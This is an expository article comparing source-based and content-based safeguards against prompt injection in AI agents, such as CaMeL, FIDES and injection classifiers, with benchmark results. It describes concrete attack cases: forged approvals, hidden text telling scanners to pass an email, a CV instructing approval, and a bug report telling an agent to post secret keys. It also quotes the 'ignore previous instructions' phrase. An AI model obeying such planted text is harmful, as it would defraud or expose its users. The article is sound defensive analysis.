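# Trusting a source's declaration or judging the content itself in AI safeguards

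## The choice between checking the source and checking the content

An AI safeguard decides what may pass into or out of an AI system. This can be the text an agent reads, the documents a developer trains a model on, the actions an agent proposes, or the requests users make. An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for instance to send mail or move money. A safeguard can base its decision on provenance, meaning where the material came from and what has happened to it since. It can also use content judgment, which means examining the material's wording or effect at the moment of use, usually with a classifier or a second language model. Safeguards seldom observe provenance directly. They rely on a declaration, which is a statement of source, identity or purpose, and often turn it into a source label such as "trusted" or "untrusted".

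*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads a company's email and can issue payments. The assistant receives a message asking for a travel refund and containing the sentence "this request has been approved by the department head".

A safeguard that goes by source checks which channel a message came through. For example, the system labels a message from outside the company untrusted, and a rule bars untrusted text from triggering payments. The system needs a correct record of the channel, and someone must decide in advance what that channel may cause, but nobody has to interpret the message. This is sensible because, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a manager's request to transfer funds is routine, while a stranger's may be catastrophic even if the wording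 is the same. But the rule can block legitimate payments and allow fraudulent ones. If an outside message truthfully reports that the department head approved a refund, the assistant ignores it and the employee goes unpaid. If a thief has taken over the department head's account, a forged approval arrives on a trusted channel and the rule lets it through.

A safeguard that checks content estimates whether the message is an attack. It usually looks for prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads as data causes the system to act against its user's wishes. The best-known form is a blunt command to ignore previous instructions. The refund message instead contains only a claim, which reads the same whether it is true or false.

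Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether classifiers could detect false claims of authority from an email's content alone, using 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. In one version, that clause claimed an authority the user had never granted, such as a company policy that pre-authorised the assistant to reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers of this type learn to catch override phrases, which these emails didn't contain, so the result doesn't measure how well they do their intended job. It does show that checking an email's wording can't settle a factual question, such as whether the user granted the authority it claims.

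Reading more closely can't help the assistant tell a real approval from a forged one if the evidence in front of it is identical in both cases. Whatever policy it follows, it will pay with the same probability *p* in each case. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability *p* and turns away the honest claimant with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates always add up to one, so a stricter policy only trades one error for the other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a version of this result, which holds only if such indistinguishable cases exist. More evidence, such as a call to the department head, a signature or a look at the books, can distinguish them.

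*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes an auditing system that stopped a fraudulent refund by checking the payment record. An agent was about to refund $3,612.59 because a document planted by an attacker claimed that the customer's earlier refund had never arrived. The system traced the claim to that document, found that the payment record already listed the order as refunded, and blocked the call. Two legitimate refunds in the same session went through.

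### Three grades of declaration

The value of a source check depends on who makes the declaration. The weakest kind of declaration is one that comes from the material being checked. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is a joke standard based entirely on such declarations. It was issued on 1 April as RFC 3514, in the series of documents that includes the internet's technical standards. Firewalls have trouble telling malicious packets (the small units in which data crosses the internet) from unusual but harmless ones. Bellovin therefore gives an unused bit in each packet's header a meaning, 0 for harmless and 1 for evil. Attack programs must set the bit to 1, and firewalls must drop every packet that has it set and let the others in. Bellovin notes under "Security Considerations" that the whole scheme depends on the bit being set correctly.

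Such a flag would be useful among cooperating parties, like a "fragile" sticker on a parcel. It fails against an adversary because only the attacker knows that a packet is evil, and the attacker gains by leaving the bit at 0. Attackers have since used false declarations in real attempts to deceive AI systems. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. Hidden text in the email instructed any language model scanning it to classify it as benign.

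An agent's account of its own actions also belongs in this grade. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent asks permission to email a weekly report to the boss, but its description omits that the tool call also sends a blind copy to a second address. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the description. All fifteen refused when the software between the agent and its tools showed them a card built from the call itself. This was a single scenario, and the card also had a risk note pointing out the two recipients, which probably helped. Self-declarations don't always persuade models. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a test in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models, though the models were only resisting the claim and got no use out of it.

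A label written by the receiving system deserves more trust than one written by the sender, even if the two look identical. Mail servers record the results of their checks in a line at the top of each message. *Authentication-Results Header Field* (Kucherawy, 2019) defines the format. A spammer can type such a line into a message before sending it, so the standard requires the receiving server to delete any incoming line that claims to come from inside the server's own trust boundary but did not arrive directly from another trusted server. In a thread on the Postfix-users mailing list, an administrator asks how to do this without also deleting the lines that the server's own filters add. The label is therefore reliable only if the receiver correctly tracks which lines came from its own systems.

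The strongest declarations of origin are authenticated by cryptography, so a recipient can verify them without trusting every system along the way. Email has had this for years in DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The sending organisation signs a message with a private key and publishes the matching public key in the internet's directory of domain names. The recipient's server uses the public key to confirm that the domain's owner took responsibility for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Service Overview* (Hansen, Crocker and Hallam-Baker, 2009), a valid signature does not show how the signer behaves or verify the name in the "From" line, and a message that was untrustworthy when sent will be "equally untrustworthy" on arrival.

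An authentic source can still be wrong or malicious. A department head can approve the wrong invoice by mistake or knowingly sign a fraudulent one. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged attacks on personal assistants. Attacks in emails from trusted senders succeeded 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% for those in web pages. They tuned the attacks separately for each channel, so part of the gap may come from differences in wording rather than in trust.

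A trusted channel may also carry text written by strangers. *Securing a European Bank's Financial AI Assistant*, the security firm Blue41's account of its own work, describes how text in a payment reference can reach a bank's assistant through the bank's own records. Approved lists have a similar weakness. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, told a conference that lists of permitted commands had made some attacks easier because the lists already included the commands the hijacked agent needed (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

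### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is possible because developers combine their own instructions with outside text in one prompt. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, but engineers can fix it by making the database treat user input only as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. David C therefore prefers an older comparison and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

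*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the older case. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

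Hardy considers the obvious fixes, which all inspect the file name. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to keep the list of them up to date. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. He favoured capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user can then give the compiler only access that the user already has. An email assistant is in much the same position, because it can make payments on its owner's behalf and strangers write some of the text that steers it.

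### Biba's integrity rule

Eleven years before Hardy's article, Kenneth Biba set out a general rule for such cases in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Under this rule, low-integrity data must not influence high-integrity data. Every program *s* and data object *o* has an integrity level, *I*(*s*) or *I*(*o*). A program may read an object only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*), and may change an object only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*). If a program reads object A and then writes to object B, then *I*(B) ≤ *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(A), so B cannot rank above A. Likewise, the last object in a longer chain of reads and writes cannot rank above the first.

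The rule does not depend on content, and it is restrictive. The report acknowledges that it puts many objects out of a program's reach, and that the guarantee holds only to the extent that someone has assigned the levels properly. Under the strict rule, a program that can issue payments could not open outside email.

The report also describes looser versions of the policy. Under its "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to min(*I*(*s*), *I*(*o*)), the lowest level it has touched. The assistant may open the email, but then it can no longer pay. David C passes on nearly the same advice for language models, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The report describes the policy as disagreeable in practice, because a program can disable itself by reading the wrong thing and must start afresh to recover. Under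 the "ring" policy, the program can read anything and keep its level, but it must validate what it reads, which again requires judging the content.

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on an email assistant. The system used information-flow control, which attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation and blocks actions forbidden for data with those labels. The attacks hid instructions in the pixels or metadata of a logo in an email signature. They succeeded 62.5% of the time against both a keyword scanner and a pattern matcher, but never against labels that the system signed when a tool decoded the image. Both scanners were weak, however, and the test used only 24 payloads. With the labels in place, the assistant completed only 67% of its legitimate tasks. This rose to 100% after the researchers added endorsement, a deliberate,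 authorised step that raises untrusted material to trusted.

### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful items that a check catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A safeguard that blocks everything has perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%, so neither number is very informative alone.

The choice also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages a month, ten of them attacks, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches nine attacks and flags about 100 innocent messages, so roughly eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

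Measured figures are often worse than that. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) found that Prompt Guard missed between 28.0% and 53.8% of injections across four datasets, although other detectors missed almost none on three of them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measured false alarms on harmless prompts that are hard to classify. One detector wrongly flagged 59.1% of the prompts with an instruction-like structure and 24.7% of those without. Ordinary mail should be easier to classify, but a genuine approval is often phrased as an instruction.

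Like content checks, source rules can miss harmful messages and block legitimate ones. A rule that stops all outside email from triggering payments blocks every approval sent from outside, whether forged or genuine, and misses every forged approval sent from a stolen internal account.

| Error | In the payment case |
|---|---|
| Harmful material trusted because of its label | The assistant pays on a forged approval from the department head's stolen account. |
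| Harmless material blocked because of its label | The assistant ignores a real approval because it came by outside email. |
| Harmful content passed | The classifier finds no attack wording in a forged approval, and the assistant pays. |
| Harmless content flagged | The classifier quarantines a real approval because "pay this today" resembles an injected command. |

A mislabelled source is untrusted material that carries a trusted label, or the reverse. Evasive content is harmful material that a content check passes as harmless.

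The same choice comes up outside email. A developer assembling training data can accept documents because they come from a reputable publisher, or can screen each one for harmful material. A monitor, which is a program or model that reviews another AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions, can accept that system's explanation of what it is doing or inspect the action itself. When a user who claims to be a nurse asks for the lethal dose of a drug, the company that runs the model has to decide whether to verify the claim, trust it, or disregard it and judge the request.

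## The case for deciding by source

Supporters of source rules argue that judging content is difficult because a detector has to recognise every attack it meets, including attacks that nobody has written yet. A rule such as "text from outside the company cannot trigger a payment" applies whatever the text says, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the attack.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents. Part of their argument is that engineers did not bring SQL injection under control by getting better at spotting malicious input. The fix that worked for databases isn't available inside a language model, so they conclude that software outside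 the model has to decide which actions may go ahead.

If a defence only makes attacks less likely to work, attackers can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks with planted instructions. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The actual rates are lower, so the attempts are not independent, but attackers still succeed far more often when they can keep trying. These figures measure the model's own resistance, though any detector that misses some attacks has the same problem.

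Source rules are also easier to inspect. In computer security, a component that checks every access to something valuable is called a reference monitor. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force required such a component to be always in use, tamperproof and small enough to verify. A few lines of code that compare two labels can be small enough to verify, unlike a large neural network. The rules also don't depend on the model behind them, so a company can add them to a model whose internals it cannot see or change, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

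### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into two language models. A privileged model plans and never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example, in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm. CaMeL handles it like this:

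1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends a message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and records where they came from.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages. It must return an email address and nothing else.
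4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable with two tags, one for its sources and one for the people who may read it. The privileged model never sees the address.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose an attacker posts in the channel, telling the agent to ignore its task and remove Bob's account. The attack fails because the program has no step that removes accounts, and the only model that reads the post cannot add one. But if the attacker posts a false address for Bob, the program runs as written and sends the message to the attacker.

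Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe these as two separate kinds of protection. Splitting the models protects only the control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order. CaMeL relies on its tags and policies to protect the data flow, meaning the values that pass through those steps. Nikolaou and colleagues write one policy that forbids direct messages to any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. It would block the false address, but also the real one if Bob had posted it in the channel himself.

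Because the whole plan exists before any outside text arrives, software can check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a diagram of possible states and test it against rules such as

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "in every state on every path". The rule forbids the agent from sending money if the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. A program called a model checker searches for any path that breaks this rule. The method only approximates loops, so it can reject a safe plan, but it can find a dangerous one without running any tools.

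Fixing the plan suits tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email", but it suits an agent that operates a desktop computer much less well, because the planner must foresee every screen. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for office tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls, while their own plans for desktop tasks averaged 41.1, and roughly half of the desktop steps were fallbacks that never ran. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a desktop benchmark. It also remained vulnerable to what they call branch steering. For example, if a plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advert disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. A policy can do little to prevent this, because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do.

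### FIDES: two labels on every item

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system developed at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and can adjust to new information. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be as simple as public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data.

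Labels spread by one rule. If the system computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*),

where ⊔, called the join, gives the mildest label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both lists share. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read *x*, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read *y*, then only Ben and Cal may read *z*. The integrity half is Biba's low-water mark again, applied to a language model's prompt. FIDES counts everything in the prompt as an input to the model's answer, because nobody can reliably tell which words influenced it.

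FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if the model's prompt contained nothing untrusted when it generated the call. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient is on that data's list of permitted readers. In their tests, Costa and colleagues required each call that sent email to satisfy at least one of the two policies. Users can therefore share their own mail with anyone, provided the decision came from them.

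In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker has sent the user an email instructing the agent to forward the top email to the attacker's address. Suppose the agent reads this email and one from a colleague, and only the user and the sender of each email are allowed to read it. If the planning model reads the emails directly, the labels change as follows.

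| Step | Integrity of the prompt | Who may read its contents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | Trusted | Anyone | – |
| The agent reads both emails | Untrusted | The user only | Allowed, since reading changes nothing |
| The model obeys the attacker and tries to forward the top email | Untrusted | The user only | Blocked, since the prompt is untrusted and the attacker is not a permitted reader |

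The check works even though the attack fooled the model. But it would also block the summary, because the prompt is just as untrusted when the agent tries to write to the manager, who isn't a permitted reader either.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the planner. It stores the emails in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the planning model's prompt, so the prompt stays trusted. The planner calls a quarantined model to summarise the emails, receives the name of a second variable that holds the summary, and sends that summary to the manager. The policy allows this because the decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from the user's request. An attacker can still corrupt the summary, and Costa and colleagues mention an email with instructions for the quarantined model to return an empty one. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted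 too, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from the untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request to add to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and record that restriction in the label. The answer carries one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. That is too little to contain an instruction, so a developer may let such an answer influence an action. An attacker can still turn a no into a yes and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

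Both systems leave some gaps by design. They assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that only the data may be hostile. They don't stop an email from producing a misleading summary. Someone who can watch the agent's sequence of tool calls may also be able to infer private information from it, and the CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in CaMeL itself.

### What the systems achieve on AgentDojo

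Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024), which contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in simulations of an office workspace, a travel booking service, a bank and the chat service Slack. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacks are placed where hostile text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email or the contents of a file. Ordinary code checks whether an action such as a bank transfer or an email went through, so no language model has to judge the result.

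Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the original results, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the attack that had worked best against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, AgentDojo recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real. AgentDojo can, for instance, count an attack as successful when the agent attempts a forbidden call, even if the policy then blocks it. The policies were essential, since 21 injections succeeded when FIDES ran without them.

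This security greatly reduced the amount of useful work done, measured as the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is a plain average of the four settings.

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
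| GPT-4o, FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |
| o1, ordinary agent, no policies | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| o1, FIDES with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, handled the variables better than GPT-4o. No model can recover all of the loss, because in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, what the agent should do next depends on what it reads. Some banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

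The zero is also partly due to the test's set-up. AgentDojo has no source labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This tests whether the rules work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data won't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, includes an outside test of CaMeL with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.01% to 1.11%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may have only tried to change what the agent says, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent. When there were no attacks, CaMeL completed 76.29% of the tasks, compared with 88.66% for an undefended agent. Spotlighting, a much simpler method, marks untrusted text in the prompt and relies on the model to heed the marks. It did better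 on both measures, letting through 0.16% of attacks and completing 94.85% of the tasks. AgentDojo's standard attacks therefore leave little room for a strict source rule to show an advantage with this model.

The order reversed on part of another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where spotlighting let through 51.13% of attacks and CaMeL 13.77%. The attackers in that test supply some of the agent's tools, which violates CaMeL's assumption that tools are trustworthy. When an automated method refined the attacks step by step on a subset of the cases, the attack success rate rose from 10.75% to 26.25% with CaMeL and from 41.00% to 86.25% with no defense. CaMeL still helped considerably, but its guarantee doesn't cover a source that is wrongly trusted.

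### Attackers who know the rules

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed in advance, and a fixed test can make a defence look stronger than it is. Narisetty and colleagues note that many detectors looked nearly perfect on such tests until researchers designed attacks specifically against them. In June 2026 they therefore designed attacks specifically against a defence that works "out of band", meaning outside the text that an attacker can influence.

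The team chose Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules from the user's task and can extend them as the agent works. The attack tried to get that model to add a malicious action to the list by presenting it as a harmless step that was already authorised. The agent and the rule-writer both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the team repeated the whole experiment three times.

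| Attack success rate | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the mean success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise it. These rates are consistent with the roughly 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's developers found when they attacked their own system. The workspace row provides no evidence about the defence, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without protection. Without that row, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

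The result is limited evidence for source rules. The attack did worse than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant for the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. So the low figure could reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. They used one attack template, eight user tasks per setting and one weak model, and they did not try attacks that use only tools the rules already allow. The experiment supports checking actions outside the model, which CaMeL and FIDES also do, but it doesn't test source labels, because Progent doesn't track where the values in a tool call came from. With standard attacks present, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

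### FIDES as a product

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), argues for source rules on the grounds that even a model that is good at resisting attacks offers no guarantee, and "the agent only has to be wrong once".

Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker files a plausible report with a footer claiming that the user is a maintainer who has authorised access to the project's secrets. In the footer, the attacker also tells the agent to read a file of passwords and keys and post the contents as a public reply. FIDES labels the report untrusted and public. If the model believes the footer and opens the file, FIDES allows this but labels the file's contents private, so everything in the prompt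 now counts as private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public material, so FIDES blocks the comment or, if the developer prefers, asks the user to approve it. FIDES would also block calls to a tool that changes files, because the developer has set that tool to reject any call made while untrusted text is in the prompt.

The feature is experimental, and Microsoft lists several limitations. Once an untrusted report enters the prompt, the rest of the session stays untrusted unless someone explicitly removes it. The approval prompts are coarse, and developers must label their own data sources. The announcement says the system treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but Microsoft's documentation says it is untrusted by default. Under the first default, a forgotten label lets an attack through, while under the second it only blocks some legitimate work. The documentation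 also describes a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can see what the rules would have stopped.

### Blocked work and endorsement

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors also worked on FIDES, argues against dismissing an agent as not much use because it finishes 61% of its tasks instead of 84%. It calls that comparison unfair because real agents don't run unsupervised. GitHub Copilot's chat assistant, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. An agent with source rules needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule, so the useful comparison is how often each agent interrupts its user.

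In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels and policies reduced this to 32.4 without lowering the completion rate, and FIDES needed 18.8. The share of tasks finished without human help was 24.3% for the first agent, 35.5% with labels and policies, and 50.1% with FIDES. It reached 59.1% with a new version called Prudentia, in which the planning model is given the rules and tries to avoid breaking them.

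Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted material. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its prompt becomes untrusted and the user must approve all ten actions individually. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again.

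Endorsement would be worthless if anyone could grant it. A sensible test is whether the endorser could have ordered the action directly. The refund email in the earlier example can't endorse itself by stating that the department head approved it, and neither can the employee who sent it. The department head can, over a channel that the system can authenticate. In practice there are several candidates:

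- **The user**, for actions within the user's own authority. In Prudentia, the planning model may suggest asking, but fixed rules decide when a person's consent is necessary, so an injected instruction can't skip the question.
- **The developer or the organisation**, in advance. A policy that lets a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence the calendar is an endorsement of this kind.
- **The original request.** Someone who asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number has implicitly authorised it to look the number up. *APEX* turns this into a system. Before the agent reads anything from outside, it works out from the request which actions are allowed and which sources may supply each detail.
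- **A classifier.** Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt injection detector has passed it. They warn that this can dilute the guarantee, which then becomes only as good as the detector.

Deciding by source still requires judgment. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals in tests without attacks and assumed that the person would always answer correctly, but real users who see many prompts start to click through them. Endorsement reduces the number of prompts but makes each one matter more. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, a user who approves each action separately would be asked about the strange one, whereas a single endorsement would cover all eleven. The user therefore has to read the email properly before endorsing it, which is a content check by a human.

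People can also endorse untrusted text without noticing. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes a stranger's text into it, that text becomes trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues regard the deepest open problem for these systems as tasks in which an important action has to depend on untrusted content. They say that nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks a system can make secure.

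## The case for judging content in context

Supporters of content judgment reply that much of what people want from an agent depends on untrusted text. An agent may have to follow a checkout page's instruction to log in before it can buy something, use a one-time code from a bank's email to open an account, or rely on an employee's message that the department head has approved a refund before paying the employee. An agent that never acts on outside text can't complete these tasks, and training a model to distrust such text can have the same effect. *RAISED* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to handle a password change from start to finish. The original model fetched the verification code with its tools and completed the change, but a version trained to resist injection stopped at that step and asked the user for the code.

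An agent also can't tell from an instruction's wording alone whether to follow it. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to delete the file with ID 13. This is routine if the user wants old files cleared out, but sabotage if a stranger planted it in a document. They conclude that whether an action is secure depends on its context, including what the user asked for, what has happened so far and which sources the system has authenticated.

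Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, point out that people judge requests in context all the time. In their hypothetical example, a drive-through customer orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker considers what the customer said, who is asking and what is normal in the job, and can ask the boss if unsure. Schneier and Raghavan also show that this defence is imperfect, describing a scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants posing as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees.

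*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. In every task, the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party and revise its plan along the way. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o. ProtectAI and PIGuard are classifiers, like Prompt Guard 2. DRIFT makes a plan but can approve changes to it.

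| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

CaMeL fixes its plan before reading anything, so it was bound to fail a benchmark made entirely of tasks that need replanning. Its score of zero doesn't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work. Two of the three content checks did almost as badly, because they misclassified the helpful instructions as attacks and discarded them. The third let the helpful instructions through, but also more than a quarter of the attacks. The benchmark therefore supports judging content only if the judge can tell a helpful instruction from a harmful one.

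### How an injection classifier works

An injection classifier is usually a small neural network that its developers have trained on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. It works in three steps:

1. The system gives the classifier a text, such as an email or the output of a tool. Many classifiers can read only about 512 tokens at once, so the system may split a longer text and keep the highest score from any part.
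2. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the text looks more like the attacks in its training data.
3. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5. If the score is higher, the system discards the text, or stops the task and asks a person.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms. AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier for the paired emails, covers all thresholds at once. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates ranking from decision quality at a particular threshold, because a classifier that ranks well may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

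In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers on the text that agents read. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these outputs, including one that read only "Password updated.", which it gave a score of 1.00. Since one task can involve several outputs, these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the outputs, and a newer classifier from Horizon-Labs flagged none.

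Liu then set each classifier's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate and counted the attacks caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. Horizon-Labs' classifier, trained on text resembling tool outputs, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 37.7% on BIPIA. A classifier works best on text like its training data, so a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will do on others.

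A classifier may learn cues that have nothing to do with the attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read an agent's internal activity instead of its text. They found that position in the conversation and text length alone were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard test of such probes. When the attack was removed, conventionally trained probes still flagged a median of 80% of conversations at the point where it would have appeared. Adding such harmless versions of the conversations to the training data cut this to 17%. In applications not seen in training, the new probes still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the old ones.

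### When attacks are rare

The share of flags that are real, called precision, follows from three numbers:

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)),

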